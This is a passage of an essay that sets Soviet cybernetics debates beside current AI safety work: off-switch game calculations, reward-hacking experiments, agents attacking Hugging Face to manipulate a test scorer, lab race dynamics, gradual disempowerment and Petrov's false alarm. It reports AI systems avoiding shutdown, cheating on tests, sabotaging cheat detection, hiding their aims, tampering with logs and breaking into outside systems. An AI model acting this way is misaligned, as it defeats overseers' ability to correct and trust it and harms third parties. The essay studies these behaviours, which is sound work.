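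Nick Bostrom (2012), a philosopher at Oxford, developed this into two claims in *The Superintelligent Will*, neither of which requires a machine to hate anyone or enjoy power. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not have decent aims. The second is that machines with very different final goals will tend to share certain instrumental goals, including staying in operation, keeping their goals unchanged, and gaining knowledge and resources.

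Kolman and Samuel could accept the premises. The final goal comes from a person, as they said, and the rest are "subsidiary intentions". The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a machine can act against the person who gave it its goal, and less about where its goals come from. Bostrom's point about unchanged goals makes the problem worse, because a maker who notices a bad goal will try to change it, and the machine has reason to prevent that.

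A serious objection is that both arguments describe a system that considers every action open to it and picks the one that best serves its goal, whereas the chess program Kaissa considered only moves on a board. Kaissa could not have resisted being unplugged, however well it played. Some people in the West have also argued that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites an interview with Facebook's artificial intelligence expert as an example. This is right for a program like Kaissa, but it stops being right when engineers give a machine a wide range of actions in the world and a way of predicting their results, because the machine's own continued running then becomes one of the things it can affect.

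### The price of being certain

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the fault lay in the field's standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. If people leave something out of the objective, a more capable machine does more harm. He proposed that a machine should aim at what people want while remaining uncertain what that is, and should treat their behaviour as evidence.

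The game works out the simplest case. A robot can do one of three things:

1. carry out some action at once, without allowing anyone to intervene;
2. announce the action and wait, so that a person can allow it or switch the robot off;
3. switch itself off.

The action is worth *U* to the person, and being off is worth 0. The person knows *U*. The robot wants *U* to be high but has only a probability for each possible value.

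Suppose the value *U* of a robot's action is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it waits, a well-informed person allows the action when it is worth +10 and presses the switch when it is worth −20, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot's incentive to keep its switch working is the value of waiting minus the better of the other two results, or 6 − 0 = 6. The robot has this incentive without being programmed to obey, because the person knows the value of *U* and the robot does not.

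The rest depends on how sure the robot is and how well the person decides. The last column below assumes that the person decides wrongly one time in twenty, whichever decision is right.

| Probability the robot gives to +10 | Act at once | Wait for a well-informed person | Wait for a person who errs 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 8.45 |
| 0.98 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 9.29 |
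| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

A robot that is certain of +10 gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect judge, and loses 0.5 by waiting for an ordinary one. At 0.98 it does slightly better by ignoring the ordinary judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. If the robot is certain, waiting is best only if the person never makes a mistake.

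If the robot's 0.98 is accurate, bypassing the person is better on average. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school alone, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. The danger is that the 0.98 is wrong. If the true probability is 0.6, the robot still acts at once and produces −2 on average, whereas waiting would have produced 5.3. But a designer cannot just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no information about what people want has no basis for choosing which actions to propose. Extra uncertainty also does more harm as the number of available actions grows.

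Later work tested how much the result depends on the simplifications. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the original paper's assumptions about the form of the robot's uncertainty and the person's errors, calling them typically unrealistic, and finds that the robot's choice always depends on only five statistics. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that a mistake by the programmers can remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the example above, a programmer who forgets that the action could be worth −20 produces the robot in the bottom row, even if he is careful about everything else.

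The assumption that the person knows the action's value is the hardest to accept when the machine is cleverer than its owner. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops it and finds that even a robot that shares a perfectly rational person's goals sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because it has seen something the person has not. Suppose, with the numbers used here, that the robot can tell whether the action is worth +10 and the person can't. The switch is then no longer an informed check on the robot. If she judges by the average of −2, she will press it every time and lose all the good cases. If she reasons that the robot only asks when it has seen a good case, she will approve everything.

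### Dorodnitsyn's machine at the switch

The calculation shows that Dorodnitsyn's loyal machine lacked a reason to let its masters switch it off. He gave it one main purpose, preserving them, and let feedback find the path, which puts it in the bottom row of the table. Suppose it concludes that it should drive all the cars, and values the lives saved at +10. Its masters would value the plan at −20 because they would lose the choice of whether to drive, but that loss does not appear in the machine's purpose. Their reaching for the switch therefore gives it no more information about whether its plan is good than a lightning strike would.

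The machine also gains more from disabling the switch when its masters are more likely to press it. If the chance is one in twenty, the machine loses 0.5 by waiting, and if the chance is even, it loses 5. Dorodnitsyn's machine would have the strongest reason to disable its switch when its masters objected most.

In Dorodnitsyn's scheme, as in Watt's governor, the controller uses feedback to measure how far *x* is from the target *x\**. Russell and his colleagues use a different kind of feedback, in which a person's objection is information about *x\** itself. Dorodnitsyn's other model, the dog, is closer to this. A dog that looks up before it takes meat from the table is doing something like announcing an action and waiting. If he had built that habit into his machine instead of the "simple idea" of preservation, he would have come close to Russell's proposal half a century earlier. He would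 still have had to say which person the machine should check with, a question that doesn't arise in the off-switch game because it has only one person.

### What training puts in

Samuel and Dorodnitsyn both assume that somebody writes the goal down, and the mathematics of the game depends on the same assumption. Engineers now build the most capable systems differently, by training large networks, distant descendants of the Perceptron, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, the system tries a task, a program scores the result, and the training procedure changes the numbers to make behaviour like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Samuel chose the terms of his scoring formula himself and only the weights changed, but nobody chooses the terms in a large network. The score is outside the system, and the system ends up pursuing whatever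 goal the adjustments have produced.

Suppose a system earns a point on a programming task if all the tests pass. It can earn the point by writing a correct program, or by making the testing program report success without running the tests. Researchers call the second method, which the engineers did not intend, reward hacking.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the consequences in a controlled experiment, described in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They started with a language model that had learned only to continue text. They gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks that the company had used in its own training and that they knew were open to those cheats. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. They then tested it on matters for which it had received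 no reward.

In half of its answers to simple questions, such as what its goals were, the model produced reasoning about how to hide its real aims. When it worked on the project's own software, it tried in 12 per cent of attempts to sabotage code meant to detect cheating, although its training had never rewarded sabotage. Ordinary safety training through conversations then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. Its makers would have missed this if they had checked it only in conversation.

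The researchers ran the training again with the same tasks and scoring, but told the model in its instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. They suggest that the model had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with general bad faith, so when it learned to cheat against its instructions, it began to act in bad faith in other ways too. If so, some of the model's behaviour came from the habits of the people who wrote that text.

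The experiment is limited as evidence about accidents, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose vulnerable tasks to see what would follow. It shows that a flawed score can produce kinds of behavior that nobody rewarded, but not how often this happens when engineers are trying to prevent it.

### The agents and the scorer

An accident of this general kind became public in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could carry out computer attacks. It used many copies, or agents, that were supposed to work in isolation from one another. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. OpenAI published an account on 26 August, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) listed questions it left unanswered.

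Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a separate account on the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days on OpenAI's premises. Two of them are members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third is a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked. In a summary that appeared a day later, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents had a way of cheating on the whole test within four hours, then spent days working to get the scorer to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

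This resembles Omohundro's chess robot in some respects. The agents' task was to get a good score on the test. To do so, they pursued a chain of other goals, ending with an attack on a company that had nothing to do with the task. Their behavior isn't evidence of a wish to survive or to rule, and it can be explained without one. It also differs from the case of Wiener's bottle factory, which made the bottles its owner had ordered.

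A LessWrong discussion of the report quotes the reasoning of an agent that concluded another agent was probably behaving maliciously and declined to take part. If some agents refused and hundreds joined, the makers' specification did not settle whether an agent would take part, which fits badly with the idea that makers specify a machine's intentions in advance. But the agents had read different messages and may have come from more than one model, so they did not necessarily have different goals.

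The evidence is weaker than the experiment's in other ways. Nobody ran a matched group of agents with a different training history. Investigators can read an agent's written reasoning, but that reasoning may not be what caused its actions. The three did say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A critic in the same LessWrong discussion objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms of access and wanted the kind of independence that plane crash investigators have.

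### Whose error it was

Samuel would have blamed the engineers in both cases. In one, they wrote a score that rewarded cheating. In the other, they put agents trained to attack computers where they could reach one they should not have. The documents, tasks and instructions all came from people. On this reading, the machines have revealed no goals of their own, and calling their conduct "unintended" only excuses careless work. This reading is useful because it directs attention to people who can do better next time, and courts will probably prefer it when somebody has to pay for the damage.

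As a statement about causes, however, the claim is true of anything people make, so no experiment could count against it. It bears on safety only if it makes a prediction, and the natural one is that the conduct will stop once the makers correct the errors they can find. The rival claim predicts that training will keep producing aims that the makers neither chose nor could have inferred from their specifications, even after they have corrected every error they know of.

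An experiment could distinguish the two readings. Engineers would train two groups of systems on the same tasks, one with a score known to be faulty and the other with a score that independent checkers had tried hard to cheat and failed. Before testing, the makers would write down how they expected each group to behave in situations outside the training, including some in which a system could prevent its own shutdown. If the second group behaved as predicted and the first misbehaved only in ways the fault suggested, there would be good reason to find Samuel's reading reassuring. If the carefully trained group also protected itself or deceived its makers, and they had not predicted it, the fact that its goals came from humans would offer no protection.

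MacDiarmid and colleagues obtained part of this result, and it supports both sides. When they prevented the model from cheating during training, the wider misconduct did not develop, as Samuel's reading predicts. But an engineer who inspected only the faulty score would have predicted cheating on programming tests and not the sabotage. He also could not have learned from the score that one extra sentence in the instructions would largely determine whether the wider misconduct developed. The researchers could correct the error, but they learned how far its effects reached only by examining the finished model.

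Nobody has published the corresponding test for the Hugging Face incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs produced the conduct, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. If OpenAI could identify the runs, change them, and show that new agents left the scorer alone in tests they had not seen, its engineers would have found something like a linkage connected the wrong way round. If the new agents were honest on the old test but attacked the scorer of a new one, correcting the known error would only have taught them where not to cheat. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

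## Second point of dispute: do social ownership and human participation keep machines under control?

An investigation that lasts weeks or months is useful only if somebody can make the company wait for its findings, and competition gives the company a reason not to. For reasons like this, Kolman blamed capitalism for the danger of automation and expected socialist planning to remove that danger. Other Soviet authors counted on people working alongside the machine, like the dispatcher who confirms what a port's program proposes. Both replies rely on how people organise themselves around a machine rather than on what goes on inside it, so the record of companies, ministries and control rooms is evidence of whether they work.

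### Two laboratories and one owner

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic, which ran the reward-hacking experiment, conceded part of Kolman's case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the risks of AI more acute. He had become convinced that companies should slow down because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, much as Good had expected, and because agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers.

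Such a race can happen without greedy or reckless people. Suppose two laboratories are each deciding whether to spend a year on safety checks. Together they can earn 100. They split it equally if they make the same choice, but if only one skips the checks, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If there is an accident, each loses 300. The probability of an accident is 1 per cent if both check, 5 per cent if one skips and 10 per cent if both skip. The table shows what each can expect on average.

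| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | A 47, B 47 | A 5, B 65 |
| A skips | A 65, B 5 | A 20, B 20 |

A and B each gain by skipping checks, whatever the other does, so both end up with 20 when they could have had 47. A single owner of both laboratories would order checks in both, because the combined total would then be 94, compared with 70 if one skipped and 40 if both did. The Soviet claim is right to the extent that putting all the competitors under one owner removes the reason to hurry that competition gave them.

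The owner must own all the laboratories, though. If A and B belong to two different states, the figures stay the same, and a ministry that owns every laboratory in its own country still competes with the foreign one. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland (2026) points out in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that America's lead over China is nowhere near that long, so the two countries would probably need an agreement.

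A powerful state might still notice a danger sooner than a market. The American commentator Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, wonders why this has not happened in China, where the state readily suppresses what it considers harmful. A video game trailer there, for example, appeared with the smoking blurred out. But China's AI companies are largely private, so their conduct does not test public ownership. The Chinese government may also have considered the danger and judged it small.

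Soviet industry offers a closer test of whether social ownership keeps machines under control. Homeland Security News Wire cites the Boeing 737 Max as a case of competition defeating caution, because pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. The Soviet nuclear industry had no commercial rival, but its officials still wanted to keep secrets and avoid blame. In 1983, during the start-up of a reactor in Lithuania, engineers found that inserting the control rods could at first raise the power instead of lowering it. The designers learned of this but did not alter the rods at Chernobyl, which had reactors of the same type. In April 1986 the operators there pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods went in, the power surged and the reactor exploded.

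### Fines, recruits and the case for speed

Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company with an employee's access, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an understanding with authoritarian governments. He did not propose common ownership. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the technology critic Karpf (2026) agrees with him about the race but does not trust the industry to police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its head called for restraint. In a summary posted the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he also objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators with bank supervisors. Supervisors influence banks because the government can impose serious penalties, but an evaluator invited in by a company has no comparable government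 backing.

The example of the two laboratories supports his point. An evaluator who only watches changes none of the four results. But if a government fines any laboratory 50 for skipping the checks, A gets 15 by skipping if B checks and loses 30 by skipping if B also skips, so checking is better in both cases. Any fine above 18 would have this effect, and both laboratories could stay in private hands. Kolman treated common ownership as the cure, but the cure may be an authority over the competitors that can detect and punish skipping and is not in a race of its own.

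Wiener, whom Kolman accused of overlooking capitalism, had said something similar. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (U.S. News & World Report, 24 February 1964), he explained that an automatic factory could easily produce more than its whole market would buy. He concluded that automation "no longer fits in with laissez faire", but did not say what system should replace it.

Competition can also reward caution. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He reports that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. This can work for practices that job applicants can see, but it can hardly work for how long a company waited before resuming a training run. Still, it is a reason to have more than one employer, since an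 engineer who thought Soviet reactors unsafe could not resign and join a more careful nuclear industry.

The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argues against a slowdown. Large companies can bear the cost of regulation more easily than new ones, so limits may protect the firms that ask for them. The article also notes that OpenAI, when Amodei was its research director, withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of fake news and spam, and that the model now looks primitive. In the example, such a critic would say that the table omits the benefits of fast development. If speed brought each laboratory more than 27 in extra benefits, both would be better off racing than checking.

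That is a fair objection to my invented figures, and it applies to anyone's real figures until somebody measures them. The GPT-2 example is weaker. A mistaken warning about a program that wrote text is a reason to demand evidence for the next warning, and the attack on Hugging Face is a kind of evidence nobody had in 2019. Kolman would have recognised the suspicion that a company's safety rules may serve its owners.

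### When nobody needs the weavers

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, question an assumption shared by everyone discussed so far, that some owner stays in charge of the machines. They argue that owners could lose control even if each machine does what its users ask and none plots to take power. They think economies and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because both depend on people to function. A state needs taxpayers, workers and soldiers, so it has had to educate them and give them some say. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

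If AI systems do most of the work, this pressure weakens everywhere. A company whose managers check every automated decision loses to one whose managers do not, and competing states face the same temptation to skip the checks. If a clerk can review one decision a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour day, a firm whose program makes 100,000 decisions a day needs 209 clerks to review them all. A rival that reviews none saves those 209 salaries and looks better managed until something goes wrong.

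Before the new loom arrived, a strike by nine of the ten weavers cut the ministry's output from 100 metres of cloth to 10. With the loom, the same strike doesn't reduce output. Under common ownership, all ten may still receive an equal share of the cloth, as Kolman would wish, but now only because officials choose to give it to them. Once the ministry can replace the last weaver too, it can ignore even a strike by all ten.

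Soviet history suggests that the government's need for factory workers gave them some influence over it, even though they could not vote it out. In June 1962 workers at a locomotive plant in Novocherkassk went on strike over food prices and pay. Troops killed more than twenty people, yet the government then kept the state price of meat frozen for over two decades.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the remedy a socialist would suggest, in which the state collects the wealth that machines produce and shares it out. They think this moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who live on state payments have less influence over the government than taxpayers do, while the government gains power over their income. The argument supports the Marxist idea that institutions follow material interests more than declared purposes. But it weakens Kolman's conclusion, since the people may own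 everything on paper and still have no way to make officials listen.

The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, presumably because its citizens already had strong institutions when the oil was found. Pensioners in many countries do little paid work and keep their pensions by voting. These cases suggest that people can keep influence they already have, although Norwegian pensioners live among millions of workers whom the state still needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a further weakness in gradual scenarios like this one, which is that they assume technology will advance without interruption.

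The loss of influence is also mostly a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that workers' share of American income has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century. They add that in a simple model of automation, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines take over every task. A few years of rising wages would therefore not refute the forecast.

### The driver and the wall

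Kulveit and colleagues also give a reason unrelated to efficiency for keeping people inside the system, which is that officials and soldiers can refuse an order. This helps only if they recognise in time that the order is wrong, and Wiener doubted that they would. He wrote that a car may already have hit the wall by the time the driver senses that he should stop.

His condition fits in one line. People keep control only if

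*n + j + a < T*,

where *n* is the time they take to notice that something is happening, *j* the time to judge whether it is wrong, *a* the time to act, and *T* the time before the damage becomes irreversible. A faster machine shortens *T*. Wiener added that automatic programming deprives designers and operators of an effective understanding of many stages in the machine's reasoning, which lengthens *j*. Even a slow machine can defeat its owner if *n* is long enough. The bottle manufacturer had six months, and he did not look.

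The advocates of man-machine symbiosis mostly discussed who should set the tasks and judge the results, and said less about how long judging takes. Situational management could avoid this delay by letting the program issue its decision without waiting for the dispatcher, but then nobody checked the decision. The Soviet armed forces had to consider how long human judgment takes because missiles could arrive in about half an hour.

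### Five missiles

Petrov, the officer who did not believe the Soviet early-warning computers in September 1983, was a lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker near Moscow. When the computers reported the five missiles, a red button on his panel flashed the word "Start". According to the Sun Journal, 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked towards his post above the control room, and he shouted into the intercom for them to sit down and get back to work. He later said that he was in shock for fifteen seconds.

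Petrov had little to go on apart from the small number of missiles reported. His training had led him to expect hundreds. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar had found nothing, but it could not see beyond the horizon, so this meant little in the first minutes. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, in Peace Magazine, also quotes him as having "a funny feeling in my gut". Accounts differ on what he told his superiors and when.

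Some made-up figures show how much it mattered that the computers reported only five missiles. Suppose that on a tense night the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. About one alarm in eleven would then be a real attack, which is far too many to dismiss. Suppose also that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles, while half of all false alarms would report so few. An alarm reporting five missiles would then have about a 1 in 500 chance of being real. If the computers had reported hundreds of missiles instead, as they might in nine of ten real attacks and one of ten false alarms, the chance would have been nearly even, and the same officer with the same good sense could only have guessed.

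An American false alarm in 1979 was closer to that harder case. On 9 November somebody mistakenly ran a tape from a nuclear exercise on a warning computer, and the screens showed a large attack. Bomber and missile forces went on alert before officers established that there was no attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* records that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them from getting out of control. Neither capitalism nor socialism had prevented the faults, and officials on both sides depended on people to catch them.

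Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), a blog post that quotes Petrov's later recollections, says that a single launch would not normally have been reported up the chain of command, but that after five, an automatic alert had already reached the general staff. If that is right, Petrov was only a partial safeguard, because he could dispute the alert but could not stop it from being sent.

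His superiors' response gave other officers less reason to do the same. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that they questioned him intensely, praised him and promised him a reward that he never received. They later reprimanded him over paperwork and moved him to another post. Petrov thought that the affair had embarrassed the senior officers and scientists responsible for the system. The program that should have filtered out sunlight on clouds had failed, and honouring him would have drawn attention to the failure. In theory the Soviet people owned the satellites, but they did not hear about the incident until a retired general described it in 1998, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

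### Twelve wrong suggestions

Petrov doubted the machine before it made its mistake, but most people who check machines have been given reasons to trust them. In 2023 the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in *Radiology* on the effects of such trust. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms by how likely they were to show cancer, and told them that an AI system would suggest a category for each. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

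| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists erred more than half the time, although the evidence was on the screen. The experiment was small, nobody's treatment depended on it, and the radiologists would have made some of these mistakes without any advice. But nobody was rushing them, whereas operators often have to act quickly, for example against an incoming missile. The dispatcher in the earlier example, who caught half of his program's wrong proposals, did about as well as the most experienced group.

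Engineers could use the differences between the two cases. Petrov had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like before the computer reported one, and he could check the report against another instrument. A radiologist who had to record her own opinion before seeing the computer's suggestion would have a similar basis for judging it, but she would have to do the work twice. Engineers have also begun to study how to get useful work out of a system they do not trust, by restricting what it can reach and having other programs and people check what it does.

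### Fano's river

If people cannot keep up with machines, they could stop building them. In 1964 U.S. News & World Report asked Robert Fano whether it was time to halt computer technology before it was too late. Fano was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and directed Project MAC, which was building a computer that more than a hundred people could use at once. He answered that this would be like trying to keep a river from flowing to the sea. People can build dams and waterworks to control the flow, he said, but whoever tries to stop it "is going to be swamped". He added that a computer, like a knife, is dangerous in irresponsible hands, but that nobody would ban knives just because people can kill with them.

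The knife comparison repeats Kolman's argument without the politics, since it places all the danger in the person holding the tool. It overlooks the machine that obeys a well-meaning owner too literally. The river is a better comparison, but it assumes what Fano needed to show, that the development of computers can't be stopped. A river flows without human effort, whereas computers improve because engineers build them and somebody pays for the work. The Politburo had no trouble stopping the national network that Glushkov wanted. Fano's point does hold for a laboratory that stops alone, because its rivals carry on.

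In the same article, Wiener drew a more useful distinction between knowing how to build such machines and using them. He compared the knowledge to the fruit that Adam and Eve ate, since nobody can give it back, but he observed that people need not use a new weapon as soon as they have made it. He also wanted machines that would warn people when *not* to press the nuclear button, which is close to what Petrov had to work out for himself.

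The disagreement continues. In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed anyone could build AI safely. Lifland answered that research should pause as soon as possible, to gain time and persuade China to negotiate, and should resume slowly only if the negotiations failed.

Several contributors to the Soviet debate came close to asking whether work on cybernetics should stop. Among them, Kolmogorov doubted whether artificial living beings would be worth making, and Fialkowski and Akchurin commented on unsafe automata and forbidden regions, but none of them called for a halt in these remarks. Whether another Soviet author did remains to be established. Popular books are an unpromising place to look, because the Party programme promoted cybernetics and an author who wanted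 to stop it would have had to contradict the Party in print.

### What would settle it

Researchers could test the claim about ownership by recording how long each laboratory examines a system before release and how close its nearest rival is at the time. If private companies shorten their checks whenever a rival catches up, and state laboratories under the same pressure do not, Kolman was right about ownership. If state laboratories also shorten theirs when a foreign state catches up, the problem is competition, and an authority over all the competitors matters more than who owns them. The comparison would also have to count faults that an organisation knew about and hid, since hidden faults made the Soviet reactor programme look safer than it was before the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Evaluators working inside the laboratories could collect this information if they were free to publish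 it.

To test the argument about gradual loss of influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major company decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. Those figures would measure how far people had withdrawn from decisions, but not whether they had lost anything by it. A test would also need to establish whether people whose work the state no longer needs can still change its policy. If they can, over several elections and against the wishes of those who own or run the machines, influence depends less on labour than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

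The claim about participation is the easiest to test. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of harmless luggage to see whether the screeners notice. A port could similarly slip wrong proposals into its dispatcher's ordinary shift, without warning him, and count how many he stops before the ships move. It could repeat the test as the program became faster and its real errors rarer, and record what happened to dispatchers who stopped a proposal that turned out to be sound. If dispatchers still caught nearly all the planted errors in time, the results would support the Soviet hope for a joint system well. If they caught one in five, as the least experienced radiologists did, the port would have to slow the program until somebody could check it, and ships would wait longer.
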